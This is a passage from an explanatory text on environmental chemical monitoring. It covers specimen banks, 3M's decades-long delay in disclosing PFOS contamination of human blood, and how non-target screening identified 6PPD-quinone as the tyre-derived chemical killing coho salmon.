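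Stored samples can also be used to compare countries. Sun, Covaci and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal trends of legacy organochlorines in different white-tailed eagle (Haliaeetus albicilla) subpopulations*, note that studies from different countries are hard to compare because they use different species, tissues and methods. They had one laboratory in Antwerp test feathers from 38 eagles in West Greenland (1984–2013) and 76 in Norway (1939–2015), along with 150 samples from Sweden's Baltic coast (1967–2011). A growing feather takes up chemicals from the blood, which is also why Jensen could use museum eagles to date the appearance of PCBs.

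An eagle that switches to prey higher in the food chain takes in more pollutants even if the sea is no dirtier. The team therefore used carbon and nitrogen isotopes in the feathers to adjust for diet. In Norwegian eagles, PCB levels rose from the 1930s until the 1970s or 1980s and then declined. Swedish eagles had the highest levels of PCBs and DDT, and these stayed high through the 1970s, which suggests that levels began to fall only after governments restricted the chemicals.

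Museums often treated skins and mounted birds with pesticides, and the team suspected that some of the Norwegian birds had been treated with DDT and lindane. It therefore used only the 23 frozen samples, the oldest from 1992, to study these groups of pesticides. Curators trying to protect the birds had probably ruined more than 50 years of evidence about DDT, which they had no reason to expect anyone would want to measure.

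### What freezing cannot save

Some substances evaporate before a sample reaches the freezer. Chemists can sometimes still detect exposure to them by measuring the breakdown products the body makes from them. *Analysis of 18 mercapturic acids in urine samples*, published in January 2026, traces 14 volatile chemicals this way in 360 German urine samples from 2000 to 2021. Chemists can't use this method on soil samples. Even for samples stored at −150°C, the Umweltbundesamt wants more tests of whether particular substances remain stable.

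Contamination is hardest to avoid when a chemical is widespread. *What Additional Factors Beyond State-of-the-Art Analytical Methods Are Needed for Optimal Generation* gives the example of DEHP, a plasticiser used in PVC, which can get into a sample during collection or handling. Chemists usually look instead for its breakdown products in urine, some of which form only in the body and so cannot come from a plastic tube.

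Choosing which samples to store also means guessing where a hazardous substance will accumulate. Milk was a good choice for PCBs and BDE-47, but its BDE-209 levels were too low to quantify in any year. BDE-209 has a half-life of about 15 days in blood, and little of it may pass into milk. Anyone who relied on milk alone could have wrongly inferred that people were not exposed to it. Fängström and colleagues conclude that blood serum is probably better for PBDEs with six or more bromine atoms.

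### Who may use up a sample

Testing a sample usually destroys it, so the banks ration their stock. Germany keeps a reserve of 60 portions from each year's collection, and going below that requires the environment ministry's consent. Researchers may not use the material to practise or develop methods. In Sweden, the museum considers applications five times a year. Its *Loans from the Environmental Specimen Bank* asks applicants to show that they need banked material and will use a "well-proven method of analysis". This prevents waste but also favours tests for familiar chemicals over newer, broader searches that might find unexpected ones.

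The German bank charges €335 for an environmental portion and €160 for a human one, the same as in 2008. One environmental portion from each of 30 years would cost €10,050, plus transport and analysis. These user prices do not show what the archive costs to run.

Stored samples are scarce, which affects how researchers design their studies. *A time trend of urinary 4-methylbenzylidene camphor metabolites in young adults* (Schmidtkunz, Kupper and colleagues, 2023) tested 250 urine samples from five years between 1995 and 2019 for a sunscreen ingredient. It included no samples from between 1995 and 2005, so it would have missed a short peak in those years. *Plasticizer exposure in Germany from 1988 to 2022* (Kasper-Sonnenberg, Pälmke and colleagues, 2025) combined new tests of 420 urine samples with earlier measurements, for a total of 1,825 samples. Reusing those measurements saved a lot of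 urine, but it brought back the risk that differences between measurement campaigns would look like a trend.

### A freezer is not an alarm

In autumn 2023, the environment agency of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia followed up a suspicion by testing urine it had collected from nursery-school children in 2020–21. It found MnHexP, which the body can make from the plasticiser DnHexP (LANUV, 2024). The European Union does not authorise DnHexP because it can harm reproduction. The agency then tested urine it had kept from 2017–18 and found MnHexP at lower levels.

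The Umweltbundesamt found the same substance in adults at about the same time, and investigators traced it to a UV filter in sunscreen. In samples from April to July 2025, it was still present in 238 of 259 children and teenagers, two of whom exceeded the health-based guidance value.

The stored urine quickly showed that children's exposure went back at least to 2017–18. Without it, the agency could only have measured new samples and waited to see whether levels rose or fell. But the urine had been in storage for about five years before anyone looked for the exposure. The national bank might also have missed it, since it collects urine in winter, when people use little sunscreen.

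A bank can detect an unexpected hazard only if someone regularly analyses what goes into it. In 2008 the German bank tested incoming environmental samples for around 60 substances, all chosen beforehand. The 2023 plan adds non-target screening of fish, mussels and river sediment, in which chemists record every signal an instrument can detect and identify the substances afterwards. The plan does not specifically require the bank to keep the raw instrument files, although chemists could search them again later without using up more of the samples. In Sweden, by contrast, the museum's *Terms for lending materials from the Environmental Specimen Bank* (2023) require borrowers to send their results and raw data to a national data host.

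## Fluorinated chemicals in blood and wildlife, and who already knew

Even in a perfectly preserved sample, a chemist can find only what the method extracts and the instrument detects. The methods that revealed PCBs in 1966 missed a group of fluorinated chemicals in the same people and animals for another thirty years. The US company 3M had worked out in 1975 which of these chemicals was probably in the public's blood, but it did not tell regulators there until 1998. More monitoring might have shortened the delay, but 3M would also have shortened it by disclosing what it knew.

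PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances) are synthetic chemicals built on chains of carbon atoms, with fluorine attached where hydrogen would normally be. 3M began making them commercially in the early 1950s. Two of the best known, PFOS (perfluorooctane sulfonate) and PFOA (perfluorooctanoic acid), have eight carbon atoms each. PFOS forms when the body breaks down ingredients of 3M's stain repellent Scotchgard. 3M sold PFOA to DuPont, which used it to make Teflon. Other PFAS went into food packaging and firefighting foam.

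Much of the evidence about 3M comes from internal documents that it had to hand over in lawsuits. *Testimony of Lori Swanson* (Swanson, 2019), a statement to the US Congress, includes several of them as attachments. Swanson had sued 3M over polluted groundwater when she was Minnesota's attorney general. The company settled for $850 million on the morning the trial was due to start, so no court ruled on the state's account, and the documents are better evidence than the lawyers' arguments about them.

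### Why the usual tests failed

PFOS has a tail that repels both water and oil, and an acid head that dissolves in water. In blood, it binds to the protein albumin and does not collect in fat. Jensen's procedure for DDT began by extracting fat, so it was poorly suited to finding PFOS. Guy, Taves and Brey (1975), in *Organic Fluorocompounds in Human Plasma*, report that heptane, petroleum ether and similar solvents generally failed to extract the fluorinated material from blood plasma. Gas chromatography would not have helped much either, because PFOS and similar acids do not evaporate easily. Chemists can first convert them into more volatile compounds, but only if they already suspect which acids are present.

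Regulators' screening rules had the same gap. A standard test shakes a chemical with octanol, an oily alcohol, and water, and measures how it divides between them:

$$K_{ow} = \frac{C_{\text{octanol}}}{C_{\text{water}}}$$

DDT has a ratio of more than a million, which correctly predicts that it will build up in fat. But the ratio doesn't predict whether a chemical will bind to protein. Bowles (2022) writes in *Examining the utility of existing chemical hazard paradigms* that no one expected surfactants (chemicals that act on surfaces, as soap does) to become more concentrated up the food chain.

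In 1984, 3M's German branch hired a laboratory to test whether two of its fluorinated surfactants were biodegradable, but the laboratory used a method unsuited to fluorochemicals. Its instrument had to digest a substance before it could detect the carbon, so a chemical that had survived intact could appear to have broken down. German authorities accepted the results and published a statement that some of these surfactants were biodegradable. In a 1988 memo attached to Swanson's testimony, the 3M employee Eric Reiner warned colleagues not to "perpetuate the myth". He wrote that his division had refused to run approved tests, partly because it was certain the tests would show no breakdown.

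Liquid chromatography with tandem mass spectrometry solved the measurement problem in the 1990s. A liquid carries the sample through the column, so nothing has to evaporate. The instrument gives the molecules an electric charge, selects those of one mass, breaks them up and measures the mass of the fragments. Charged PFOS has a mass of 499 and produces a fragment of 80 from its acid group. Few other substances in blood produce that pair of masses at the same moment. Martin compares this advance with the instruments that helped Jensen identify PCBs.

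### Fluorine that did not come from the water

Like Jensen, Donald Taves made an incidental discovery. He was studying fluoride, which many American cities add to drinking water to protect teeth, and in 1968 he reported that his own blood serum contained two forms of fluorine. One mixed freely with radioactive fluoride, but the other did not, and he could detect it only after burning the sample to ash. The difference between the readings from ashed and unashed portions gave the amount of fluorine bound in organic (carbon-based) molecules.

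Guy and colleagues then tested plasma from 106 people in five cities with different amounts of fluoride in their water. Ordinary fluoride in plasma averaged 0.38 micromoles per litre in Albany, New York, where the water had almost none, and 4.3 in Andrews, Texas, where it had a lot. Organic fluorine averaged 1.2 in Albany and 1.1 in Andrews, so it was not coming from the water. Organic fluorine was measurable in 104 of the 106 samples.

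To identify it, the team purified material from 20 litres of pooled plasma and analysed it by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which uses a strong magnetic field to make fluorine atoms produce signals that depend on the atoms around them. The pattern resembled that of PFOA, except at the position next to the acid head. Guy and colleagues thought the difference might be due to an amide, an ester or possibly a sulfonic acid. PFOS is a sulfonic acid. They also suggested that the source was commercial products, such as treatments for fabric and leather.

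Their readings imply roughly how much PFOS people carried. The average was 1.35 micromoles of organic fluorine per litre, or about 26 micrograms. Fluorine makes up 65% of PFOS by weight, so if all of it came from PFOS, the concentration was

$$\frac{26}{0.65} \approx 40 \text{ micrograms per litre}$$

or about 40 parts per billion (ppb). That is close to what 3M measured directly 25 years later. The match may be partly luck, because ashing had released only 21% of the fluorine in a test sample of PFOA.

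An earlier check had found no organic fluorine in eleven kinds of animal, including horses, cows and chickens. That result supported the idea that organic fluorine came from consumer products, but nobody had tested a fish-eating bird.

### What 3M told the scientists who asked

In August 1975 Warren Guy telephoned 3M to ask whether its products could be the source. The memo of one call includes the sentence critics quote most, "We plead ignorance". The rest of the memo suggests that the staff did not yet know the answer, although Swanson treats the sentence as deception. The memo's author thought the most likely source was PFOA left over from making Teflon, but called even that "pretty far-fetched" and recommended keeping "scientists talking to scientists". He also noted that no one had mentioned the PFOA idea to Guy. In another call, a manager confirmed that 3M made PFOA but would not identify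 its other products.

3M staff attended Guy's talk in Chicago that month and saw the NMR pattern. According to an internal chronology, they then submitted ten of the company's own chemicals for the same test. On 6 November 1975, the laboratory reported that PFOS matched. *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery from Defendant 3M Company* (Plaintiffs' Executive Committee, 2022), written by lawyers for people suing over firefighting foam, quotes more cautious wording from the laboratory's report, that the blood pattern "resembled most closely" that of PFOS. A later 3M timeline indicates that the company's chemists then confirmed the match.

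From then on, the claim of ignorance is hard to defend. 3M scientists visited Guy and Taves in December and agreed to try to identify the substance. In 1976 they analysed a sample of PFOA for Taves, although their own comparison suggested the substance was PFOS. The chronology describes these contacts in detail but contains no record of anyone telling Taves about the match.

DuPont also sought an answer from 3M. *Meeting with 3M May 30* (Morrow, 1978) circulated Guy's paper inside DuPont before a meeting between the companies. According to 3M's record of a meeting that year, DuPont asked whether 3M agreed that the substance was PFOA. 3M said it disagreed but did not explain why.

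The 3M timeline also reports that the company's lawyers urged its laboratory not to reveal that the substance was PFOS. This is weaker evidence than the 1975 memos because the timeline was compiled years later from the recollections of the chemist Richard Newmark.

### Workers, monkeys and the decision not to report

3M began testing its workers' blood in 1976. Some workers at its Chemolite plant in Minnesota had up to 1,000 times the normal amount of organic fluorine. Medical examinations that winter found no abnormality that the company attributed to the chemicals. In 1977, researchers fed Scotchgard and a food-packaging treatment to rats and mice, and both products turned into PFOS in the animals' blood. 3M therefore had evidence that its products could expose the public to PFOS.

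In tests the next year, monkeys died at every dose of PFOS. The plaintiffs count 20 deaths among 28 animals. In April 1979, 3M flew nine employees to consult the toxicologist Harold Hodge, who told them "we could have a serious problem". This remark appears in the draft minutes but not in the final version.

By then, the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required manufacturers to tell the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately about information that "reasonably supports" a conclusion of substantial risk. The EPA's guidance covered any new, non-trivial harm from a chemical known to be widespread in the environment. A 3M witness testified in 2021 that the company had reviewed its findings against the EPA's criteria and decided they did not qualify. According to the Star Tribune's *3M's support for PFAS could cost taxpayers billions of dollars*, a company committee decided not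 to warn the government, then a month later "urgently recommended" reducing employees' exposure.

Outsiders learned some of 3M's findings much sooner than others:

| Finding | Known inside 3M | Available outside |
|---|---|---|
| High organic fluorine in workers' blood | 1976 | 1980, in a journal |
| PFOS in the general public's blood | 1975–77 | 1998, in a letter to the EPA |
| Deaths of monkeys given PFOS | 1978 | 2000, in full reports to the EPA |
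| Passage of PFAS into umbilical cord blood | 1981 | About 2001 |

The date for cord blood comes from a 2018 editorial by Philippe Grandjean, which the Plaintiffs' Executive Committee attached to its motion. He also writes that a short review in 1980 had mentioned the monkey studies. A diligent regulator could therefore have known by 1980 that the public had organic fluorine in its blood, that 3M's workers had far more, and that someone had tested related chemicals on monkeys, but would not have known that the main substance was PFOS.

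### Eaglets, blood banks and albatrosses

In March 1998 a committee of 3M scientists recommended reporting the contamination of the public's blood to the EPA, but an executive overruled them. Swanson tells Congress this but leaves out that 3M did report it eight weeks later, in a *TSCA Section 8(e)* letter of 15 May 1998. The letter disclosed PFOS in blood but denied that it posed a substantial risk. A follow-up notice from 3M lists 77 samples, all below 100 ppb. The May letter also cites older docket numbers that appear to date from 1980 and 1981, so the company had probably told the agency something about fluorochemicals then.

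The 3M scientist Richard Purdy thought the company was still withholding information from the EPA. His team had found PFOS in eaglets so young that they had eaten only fish their parents caught in remote lakes, far from any factory, so the chemical must have reached them through the food chain. 3M had told the EPA only that it had found PFOS in the blood of animals. Purdy resigned in March 1999, calling PFOS "the most insidious pollutant since PCB", and sent the EPA a copy of his letter. 3M supplied the missing details that May. The letter also claims a "greater than 100% probability" of harm to sea mammals, which is impossible, but he may have meant that their estimated exposure exceeded a level considered safe.

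In May 2000, 3M gave the EPA 149 internal studies, some dating from 1975, and twelve days later announced that it would phase out PFOS. The first detailed papers on the contamination came out the following year. K. J. Hansen and colleagues published the method for measuring individual fluorochemicals in blood and tissue, using samples from 3M's research. Zobel (2001), a letter from 3M to the EPA, reported that blood-bank samples drawn in 2000 from people aged 20–69 averaged 43.7 ppb of PFOS, and that one person had 1,656 ppb.

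Giesy and Kannan's *Global distribution of perfluorooctane sulfonate in wildlife* (2001) reported PFOS in fish, birds and marine mammals, including polar bears and seals, from North America, Europe, the Arctic and the North Pacific. A companion paper, *Perfluorooctane sulfonate in fish-eating water birds including bald eagles and albatrosses*, covered 161 samples from 21 species. Plasma from bald eagles in the American Midwest averaged 330 nanograms of PFOS per millilitre, roughly ten times the level in humans. The liver of a cormorant from San Diego had 1,780 nanograms per gram. Serum from albatrosses on Midway Atoll, in the middle of the Pacific, had 3–34 nanograms per millilitre.

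These surveys made global contamination public, but they were not independent of the manufacturer. In *Perfluorooctanesulfonate and Related Fluorochemicals in Fish-Eating Water Birds*, Giesy and Kannan (2001) label their full report "Prepared for 3M". In 2008 John Giesy advised the company by email to keep "bad" papers out of the literature, because they would be hard to refute in court. He also told 3M that he was reviewing about half the papers in the field for journals. Nothing in the emails suggests that the wildlife readings, which reflected poorly on 3M, were wrong. The greater concern is that other scientists may have been unable to publish their work.

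### 3M's explanation

3M writes in a history on its website that the tools to measure these chemicals directly in human blood did not exist in the 1970s. Rutherford (2019) gave Congress a similar account for the company in *Testimony of Denise Rutherford, PhD*. She said that new technology in the 1990s revealed tiny amounts of PFOS and PFOA in remote places and in the general public, and that 3M stopped making them as a precaution.

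Guy and colleagues had to pool plasma from many people to get a usable NMR pattern, so nobody could have run a routine survey that way. But identifying a substance in pooled blood doesn't require measuring it in each person, and 3M's chemists had identified it. According to the plaintiffs, the company told the press in 2000 that finding PFOS in the public was "a complete surprise". Yet in a 1998 letter, the company wrote that people had known of organic fluorochemicals in the public's blood since the 1970s.

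When Minnesota released the documents, 3M replied that they told an "incomplete and misleading story", according to RT Specialty's *Nessel targets 3M as documents indicate firm knew of PFAS harms*. Lawyers had selected the documents, as 3M said, but the chronology and the 1998 letter are in the company's own words.

Rutherford also argued that PFAS had not been shown to harm people. Exposed workers at one plant averaged 910 ppb of PFOS in 2000, about 30 times the level in the general population, and 3M's studies found no illness caused by it. Studies of workers are useful for effects on healthy adults but can miss effects on babies, so the workers' good health does not rule out harm to children. Grandjean, who was an expert witness for Minnesota, cites a 2012 study of children in which a doubling of exposure was associated with up to 50% lower levels of vaccine antibodies. The association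 does not prove that PFOS was the cause, and children exposed to PFOS are usually exposed to PFOA too.

### What disclosure could have done

If a public laboratory had tested ten times as many people in 1975, it would only have had more readings of an unnamed organic fluorine compound. Guy and Taves were already asking the right company the right question, but they lacked a list of 3M's products and some PFOS to compare with their sample. In 2019, 44 years after Guy first called, Rutherford promised that 3M would share reference samples of its chemicals with other researchers.

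3M knew about PFOS in human blood for about two decades before the EPA did. But the spread of PFOS through wildlife seems to have been news inside 3M too. Purdy dates the eaglet finding to 1998, so everyone, including 3M, might have learned something from a survey of eagles in the 1980s, given a suitable instrument.

Monitoring by outsiders can also pressure a reluctant company to investigate. In its chronology, 3M calls Guy's first inquiry the "initiating event" for its research on blood.

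A disclosure law was already in force, but it let the manufacturer judge whether its own findings were serious enough to report. The penalty was also small. In 2006 the EPA fined 3M $1.5 million for withholding studies, which was less than two days' sales if these products earned $300 million a year, as the plaintiffs say. Requiring companies to hand over product identities, reference samples and all toxicity data, whatever they think of the risk, would leave them less discretion.

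Regulators can also overlook what companies disclose. The EPA received the monkey studies in 2000, in several boxes. Grandjean found that neither the European Food Safety Authority's first opinion on these chemicals nor the EPA's 2009 health advisories mentioned the monkey study that had pointed to immune damage.

### Shorter chains

The phase-out worked, though slowly. Among 3M workers tested in both 2000 and 2016, average PFOS fell from 1,027 to 93 ppb. If it fell by the same proportion each year, the time it took to halve was

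$$\frac{16 \ln 2}{\ln(1027/93)} \approx 4.6 \text{ years}$$

The general public's average blood level fell from 30 to 5 ppb. Manufacturers switched to PFAS with shorter chains, which usually leave the body faster but do not break down easily in the environment. FOX 9's *3M faces new lawsuit over 'forever chemicals' pollution in Minnesota* reports that 3M promised to end all PFAS production by the end of 2025, and that the state has sued it again over water pollution.

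In 2024 the EPA limited PFOS and PFOA in drinking water to 4 parts per trillion each. A year later it said it would keep those limits, give water suppliers until 2031 to meet them, and withdraw its limits on several other PFAS. Since January 2026, European Union rules have limited the combined amount of 20 PFAS in drinking water to 100 nanograms per litre. In 2023 the EPA ordered companies to report what they know about every PFAS they have made or imported since 2011, including health effects, but it has repeatedly postponed the deadline.

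Measurement is a problem again with the shortest chains. Trifluoroacetic acid (TFA) has two carbon atoms, one of them carrying fluorine. It forms when some pesticides break down and when sunlight breaks down some of the refrigerants that replaced CFCs. It dissolves so well in water that ordinary treatment does not remove it. A chromatography column set up for PFOS barely holds it back, so laboratories need a different method to measure it. Stored leaves from the German specimen bank show that TFA levels have risen since the late 1980s.

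TFA leaves the body much faster than PFOS, and scientists disagree about how harmful it is at present levels. In 2025 Germany cited animal tests in proposing that the European Union classify it as toxic to reproduction. Chemists know what TFA is and can buy a pure sample, so outsiders can identify it much more easily than Guy and Taves could identify what they found. But the EPA's reporting rule does not cover TFA, because the agency's definition of PFAS requires at least two fluorinated carbons.

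## Searching samples for chemicals no one has listed

TFA is a chemical that chemists can name, but in 1972 Sören Jensen proposed systematically searching sewage sludge for stable pollutants that nobody knew about. Sludge was a sensible choice because a treatment works receives whatever a town washes down its drains, and substances that resist breakdown and dissolve poorly in water tend to stick to the solids.

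Half a century later, Martin concluded that the money for such a search had never come. He wrote in 2021 that chemists still discovered new contaminants slowly, by accident or when one researcher followed up an idea, and that no coordinated programme was screening for new persistent ones. Hollender, Schymanski and colleagues (2023), in *NORMAN guidance on suspect and non-target screening in environmental monitoring*, cite an inventory of more than 350,000 chemicals and other substances, but current monitoring can detect only tens to hundreds of them. NORMAN is a network of laboratories, mostly in Europe, that study emerging pollutants.

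Martin thinks the instruments for non-target screening are now good enough for the job.

### Target, suspect and non-target work

In target analysis, a chemist has a pure sample of each substance and looks only for those substances. Jensen's commission to measure DDT was an example. In suspect screening, the chemist lists substances that might be present, calculates their masses, and searches the recording for those masses without needing pure samples. In non-target screening, the chemist starts from the signals in the recording, without a list.

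The distinction between suspect and non-target work becomes less clear as the suspect lists grow. NORMAN members and others share their lists through an online exchange, which by May 2022 held 99 lists covering over 100,000 substances, according to *The NORMAN Suspect List Exchange (NORMAN-SLE)*. With that many substances, several may match one mass, so the chemist still has to work out which is correct.

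Suspect lists work well for finding chemicals that an institution doesn't know about but someone else already does. They are less useful for substances that form in the environment without anyone making them. Software can predict some of these substances, but adding its predictions can make a list more than ten times as long.

### From a bottle of water to a name

Contamination can ruin a sample before it reaches the laboratory. Insect repellent can be half DEET, and the concentration in a river is typically a millionth to a billionth of that, so a smear from the collector's hand is enough to give a false reading. Staff therefore carry blanks of clean water and handle them the same way as the samples.

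The chemist usually concentrates the sample by passing it through a material that holds organic substances, then washing them off with a solvent. In non-target work, the chemist cleans the resulting extract as little as possible, since anything removed might be the unknown pollutant, whereas a target method would remove everything except the target. The extract then goes through a gas or liquid chromatography column.

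As the substances emerge, the instrument gives their molecules an electric charge and weighs them. Jensen worked with masses in whole numbers, but many molecules share a whole-number mass. ITRC, a coalition of American state regulators, gives four examples with a mass of 60: acetic acid (60.0211), urea (60.0324), propanol (60.0575) and ethylenediamine (60.0687). A high-resolution instrument is accurate to about 5 parts per million, or 0.0003 at this mass, so it can easily distinguish them. Heavier molecules are harder to tell apart because many more combinations of atoms have nearly the same mass.

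One substance usually produces several signals. Some of its molecules contain a heavier carbon atom, some pick up sodium instead of hydrogen, and some break apart early. Software groups signals that have the same peak shape and come from molecules leaving the column at the same time. If it groups them badly, one substance looks like several, or two look like one.

The chemist then lists the formulas that fit the exact mass and uses the isotope pattern to shorten the list. For every 100 ordinary carbon atoms there is about one heavier one, so a molecule with 18 carbons has a second signal, one mass unit higher and about 20% as tall. Chlorine and bromine leave much stronger patterns, which is how Jensen could count chlorine atoms. Fluorine leaves no pattern because it has only one natural isotope. A chemist who leaves fluorine out will miss every PFAS, but Hollender and colleagues warn that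 allowing for it hugely increases the number of possible formulas.

A formula does not show how the atoms are connected, so the instrument also breaks up the molecules and weighs the fragments. The chemist compares these with the fragments of known substances in a library, or with those that software predicts for each candidate. One library for gas chromatography covers more than 300,000 compounds. Libraries for liquid chromatography are less developed, partly because the fragments vary more between instruments.

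To confirm the candidate's identity, the chemist buys or makes a pure sample of it, called a reference standard, and runs it under the same conditions. If the standard leaves the column at the same time as the unknown chemical and gives the same mass and fragments, the identification is secure.

### Five levels of confidence

A report that a laboratory "found" a substance could refer to almost any of these stages. Schymanski, Jeon and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying small molecules via high resolution mass spectrometry*, proposed a scale that most environmental chemists now use:

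| Level | What the chemist has | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | An exact mass of interest | Mass alone |
| 4 | One certain formula | Mass and isotope pattern |
| 3 | One or more tentative structures | Fragments and context, but rival structures remain |
| 2 | A probable structure | A close library match (2a), or evidence that rules out all rivals (2b) |
| 1 | A confirmed structure | A match with a reference standard |

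Most identifications stay at level 3. Two molecules that differ only in where a group of atoms sits on a ring, for example, can produce fragments that look the same. Hollender and colleagues write that level 2b is rare, although many scientists are tempted to claim it. They add that a substance must currently reach level 1 before it can move into routine monitoring, so a regulator who wants to act on an unknown chemical first needs someone to make a pure sample of it.

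### What killed the coho salmon

Coho salmon grow up at sea and return to fresh water to spawn. For decades, people had seen adults die in urban streams around Seattle and elsewhere in the Pacific Northwest when rain ran off the roads into the water. At some sites, 40–90% of the returning fish may die before they spawn, according to Popular Science's *Salmon are dying off and your car tires might be to blame*.

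Targeted tests had not found what was killing the coho. In 2018 researchers reported that water in which tyre particles had soaked was chemically similar to road runoff and to water from streams where coho were dying. Zhenyu Tian and colleagues started from that finding and published their answer in *Science* in 2021. ITRC describes the search stage by stage.

The team soaked tread from nine new and used tyres in water and put juvenile coho salmon in it. Within six hours, 98.5% were dead. Neither heating the water nor removing the particles made it safe, so the poison was stable and dissolved. Treatments that remove charged molecules and neutralise metals also made no difference. The water produced more than 2,000 signals, too many to identify one by one.

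The researchers therefore split the mixture into fractions and tested each on fish. Only one fraction killed them, and it contained about 295 signals. The team checked these against a list of 258 tyre chemicals and another of about 30,000 pollutants from NORMAN. It identified eleven substances, but none killed the fish when tested. Suspect screening had failed because the poison was not on either list.

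Next the team separated the mixture on three columns in parallel, each with a different coating. Each column produced one lethal fraction. These fractions still contained between 264 and 328 signals, so none was much simpler than the fraction from the previous stage. A substance that killed the fish in all three cases had to be in all three fractions, which had only seven signals in common. One of the seven, with a mass of 298.1681, was about ten times stronger than the rest.

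This method works best when a single substance is responsible. If two chemicals had been lethal only together, the columns might have separated them, leaving no lethal fraction to analyze further.

The mass fitted the formula $\mathrm{C_{18}H_{22}N_2O_2}$:

$$18(12) + 22(1.007825) + 2(14.003074) + 2(15.994914) = 298.1681$$

The team ran the three columns one after another and obtained a pinkish solid that killed every fish within four hours. The team then searched the literature on tyre rubber and used software to compare the fragments with large chemical databases, but neither search identified the chemical's structure.

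The researchers guessed that the poison had formed when an ingredient in the rubber reacted with air, which would give the poison a slightly different formula from the ingredient. They searched for similar formulas and found 6PPD, an additive that protects tyres from ozone. Its formula is $\mathrm{C_{18}H_{24}N_2}$ (ITRC's account leaves out two of the hydrogens). When they exposed 6PPD to ozone, it produced a substance that matched the poison in both mass spectrometry and nuclear magnetic resonance. They named it 6PPD-quinone.

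ITRC rates this identification at only level 3 because nobody was selling a reference standard yet. The scale is based only on mass spectrometry and chromatography, so the rating doesn't reflect the evidence from nuclear magnetic resonance. The team had isolated the poison, made it from a known ingredient and matched the two samples by two methods, so the identification was much more certain than those of most level 3 candidates.

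The team found the cause of a hazard that was already known. People had noticed the dead fish decades earlier, and the team used them to decide which signals mattered. If a laboratory had screened the same stream without knowing about the deaths, 6PPD-quinone would have been one unexplained signal among many. ITRC also notes that the poison was unusually easy to trace because it killed quickly at low concentrations. Most pollutants do slower, non-lethal damage, and a team can't test hundreds of fractions for an effect that takes years to appear.

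### A lethal concentration revised

The team first reported that 0.79 micrograms of 6PPD-quinone per litre killed half the coho. After measuring again with a commercial standard, it revised this to 0.095 micrograms, about an eighth as much. *A Review of N-(1,3-Dimethylbutyl)-N′-phenyl-p-Phenylenediamine (6PPD) and Its Derivative 6PPD-Quinone in the Environment* gives both figures and a lower one, 0.041 micrograms, from another test on juveniles. The fish in the two studies may have differed in size and age. The team had identified the chemical correctly from the start, but it needed a good standard to measure the dose accurately.

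Routine safety tests would probably have missed the danger, because testing only the additive would have given little reason to suspect what it turned into. ITRC's *Summary of acute aquatic toxicity data for 6PPD and 6PPD-q* (2024) lists a lethal concentration of 251 micrograms per litre for 6PPD itself in coho, about 2,600 times the revised figure for the quinone.

Testing the wrong fish would also have hidden the danger. *Ecotoxicology in the Context of Biodiversity Loss* reports that zebrafish and fathead minnows, which regulators commonly test, are at least a hundred times less sensitive to the quinone than coho, and compares the case with that of diclofenac and vultures. Even tests on a close relative can mislead. According to *Treading Water*, tyre water killed adult coho but had no apparent effect on chum salmon at the same concentrations.

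Manufacturers introduced 6PPD in the 1960s, according to *6PPD and 6PPD-Q Induce Mitochondrial Dysfunction in Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, about half a century before anyone identified the quinone as the cause of the deaths. Once chemists knew its structure, they found related compounds much faster. *Fragmentation Pattern-Based Screening Strategy Combining Diagnostic Ion and Neutral Loss* describes a method of finding other quinones from tyre additives by searching for fragments typical of the group.

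### What a screen cannot record

"Non-target" suggests that the chemist sees everything in the sample. But a substance has to survive extraction, come off the column in a usable form, and take an electric charge. If $E$, $S$ and $I$ are the sets of substances that pass each step, the screen can detect only

$$D = E \cap S \cap I$$

The weed killer glyphosate usually falls outside this set because, like TFA, it dissolves too well in water. Some large, oily molecules from soot and tar are also a problem because they dissolve too poorly. The most common set-up for testing water, liquid chromatography with electrospray, would also miss PCBs because it hardly gives them a charge. A laboratory that had replaced its gas chromatograph with this newer equipment could therefore fail to detect PCBs, the pollutants that inspired Jensen's proposal.

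Some substances pass every step but are too scarce to detect. Hollender and colleagues give the example of steroid hormones, which can affect wildlife at concentrations below the detection limit of a general screen. Lennon (2024) reports that software can also miss scarce compounds, and that different laboratories and programs do not always extract the same signals.

A faint signal is also less likely to yield fragments. In one common setting, the instrument breaks up only the molecules giving the strongest signals at each moment, and in an environmental sample these are often natural fats. Repeating the run while skipping signals already covered increased the number of fragment spectra by 73% in one set of groundwater samples. Another setting breaks up everything at once, but then the chemist has to work out which fragments came from which molecule.

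The choice of sample limits which chemicals a search can find. Sludge would have been a poor sample for finding 6PPD-quinone in a city where storm drains run straight into streams, and it would not have contained a drug that farmers gave to cattle. According to *The Eco-Exposome Concept*, researchers have used suspect screening widely on water and sediment but less often on blood, urine or animal tissue. PCBs and PFOS accumulate in animals, so a programme that screened only water would have had more difficulty finding them.

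### Choosing among thousands of signals

A single sample often contains thousands of signals, and a laboratory can investigate only a few. LCGC International's *Prioritization Strategies in Non-Target Screening of Environmental Samples by Chromatography* (2026) describes seven ways to rank the signals or narrow them down. For example, a chemist can discard signals that also appear in blanks, or look for patterns typical of a group such as PFAS. Comparing water upstream and downstream of a factory shows which signals the factory adds. Testing fractions of a sample on living things, as the Seattle team did, links signals to harm.

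The article uses invented numbers to illustrate how these might work together. A suspect list flags 300 signals, of which 100 remain after checks of quality and chemistry. Twenty of those pass through a treatment works largely unchanged, ten of the twenty are found in a toxic fraction, and the five with the highest predicted risk go forward for identification.

That makes the workload manageable, but a search that starts with a suspect list misses chemicals nobody has listed. 6PPD-quinone would not have been among the 300. The article recognises that incomplete databases limit this step, and a laboratory can start with other filters. But a busy laboratory will be tempted to start with the list because it gives names quickly.

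Ranking by predicted risk can go wrong in a similar way. Software can now estimate a substance's concentration and toxicity from its fragments, without a full identification. The chemist then divides the predicted concentration by the highest level expected to be harmless:

$$\text{risk quotient} = \frac{\text{predicted concentration}}{\text{predicted no-effect concentration}}$$

Suppose a stream contains 0.1 micrograms of 6PPD-quinone per litre. If the limit for coho is 0.01 micrograms per litre, the concentration divided by the limit is 10, and the signal goes to the top of the list. But if the software was trained on data from fish a hundred times less sensitive, it might estimate the limit at 1 microgram per litre. The quotient would then be 0.1, and the laboratory would investigate other signals instead.

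Ranking signals by persistence would be closer to Jensen's idea. Without assuming anything about toxicity, a laboratory could look for unknown signals that increase from year to year, or from fish to the eagles that eat them. With suitable methods, such a search might have picked out PCBs and PFOS. It would have been much less likely to find diclofenac, which animals eliminate quickly. Among thousands of signals, some will also rise by chance.

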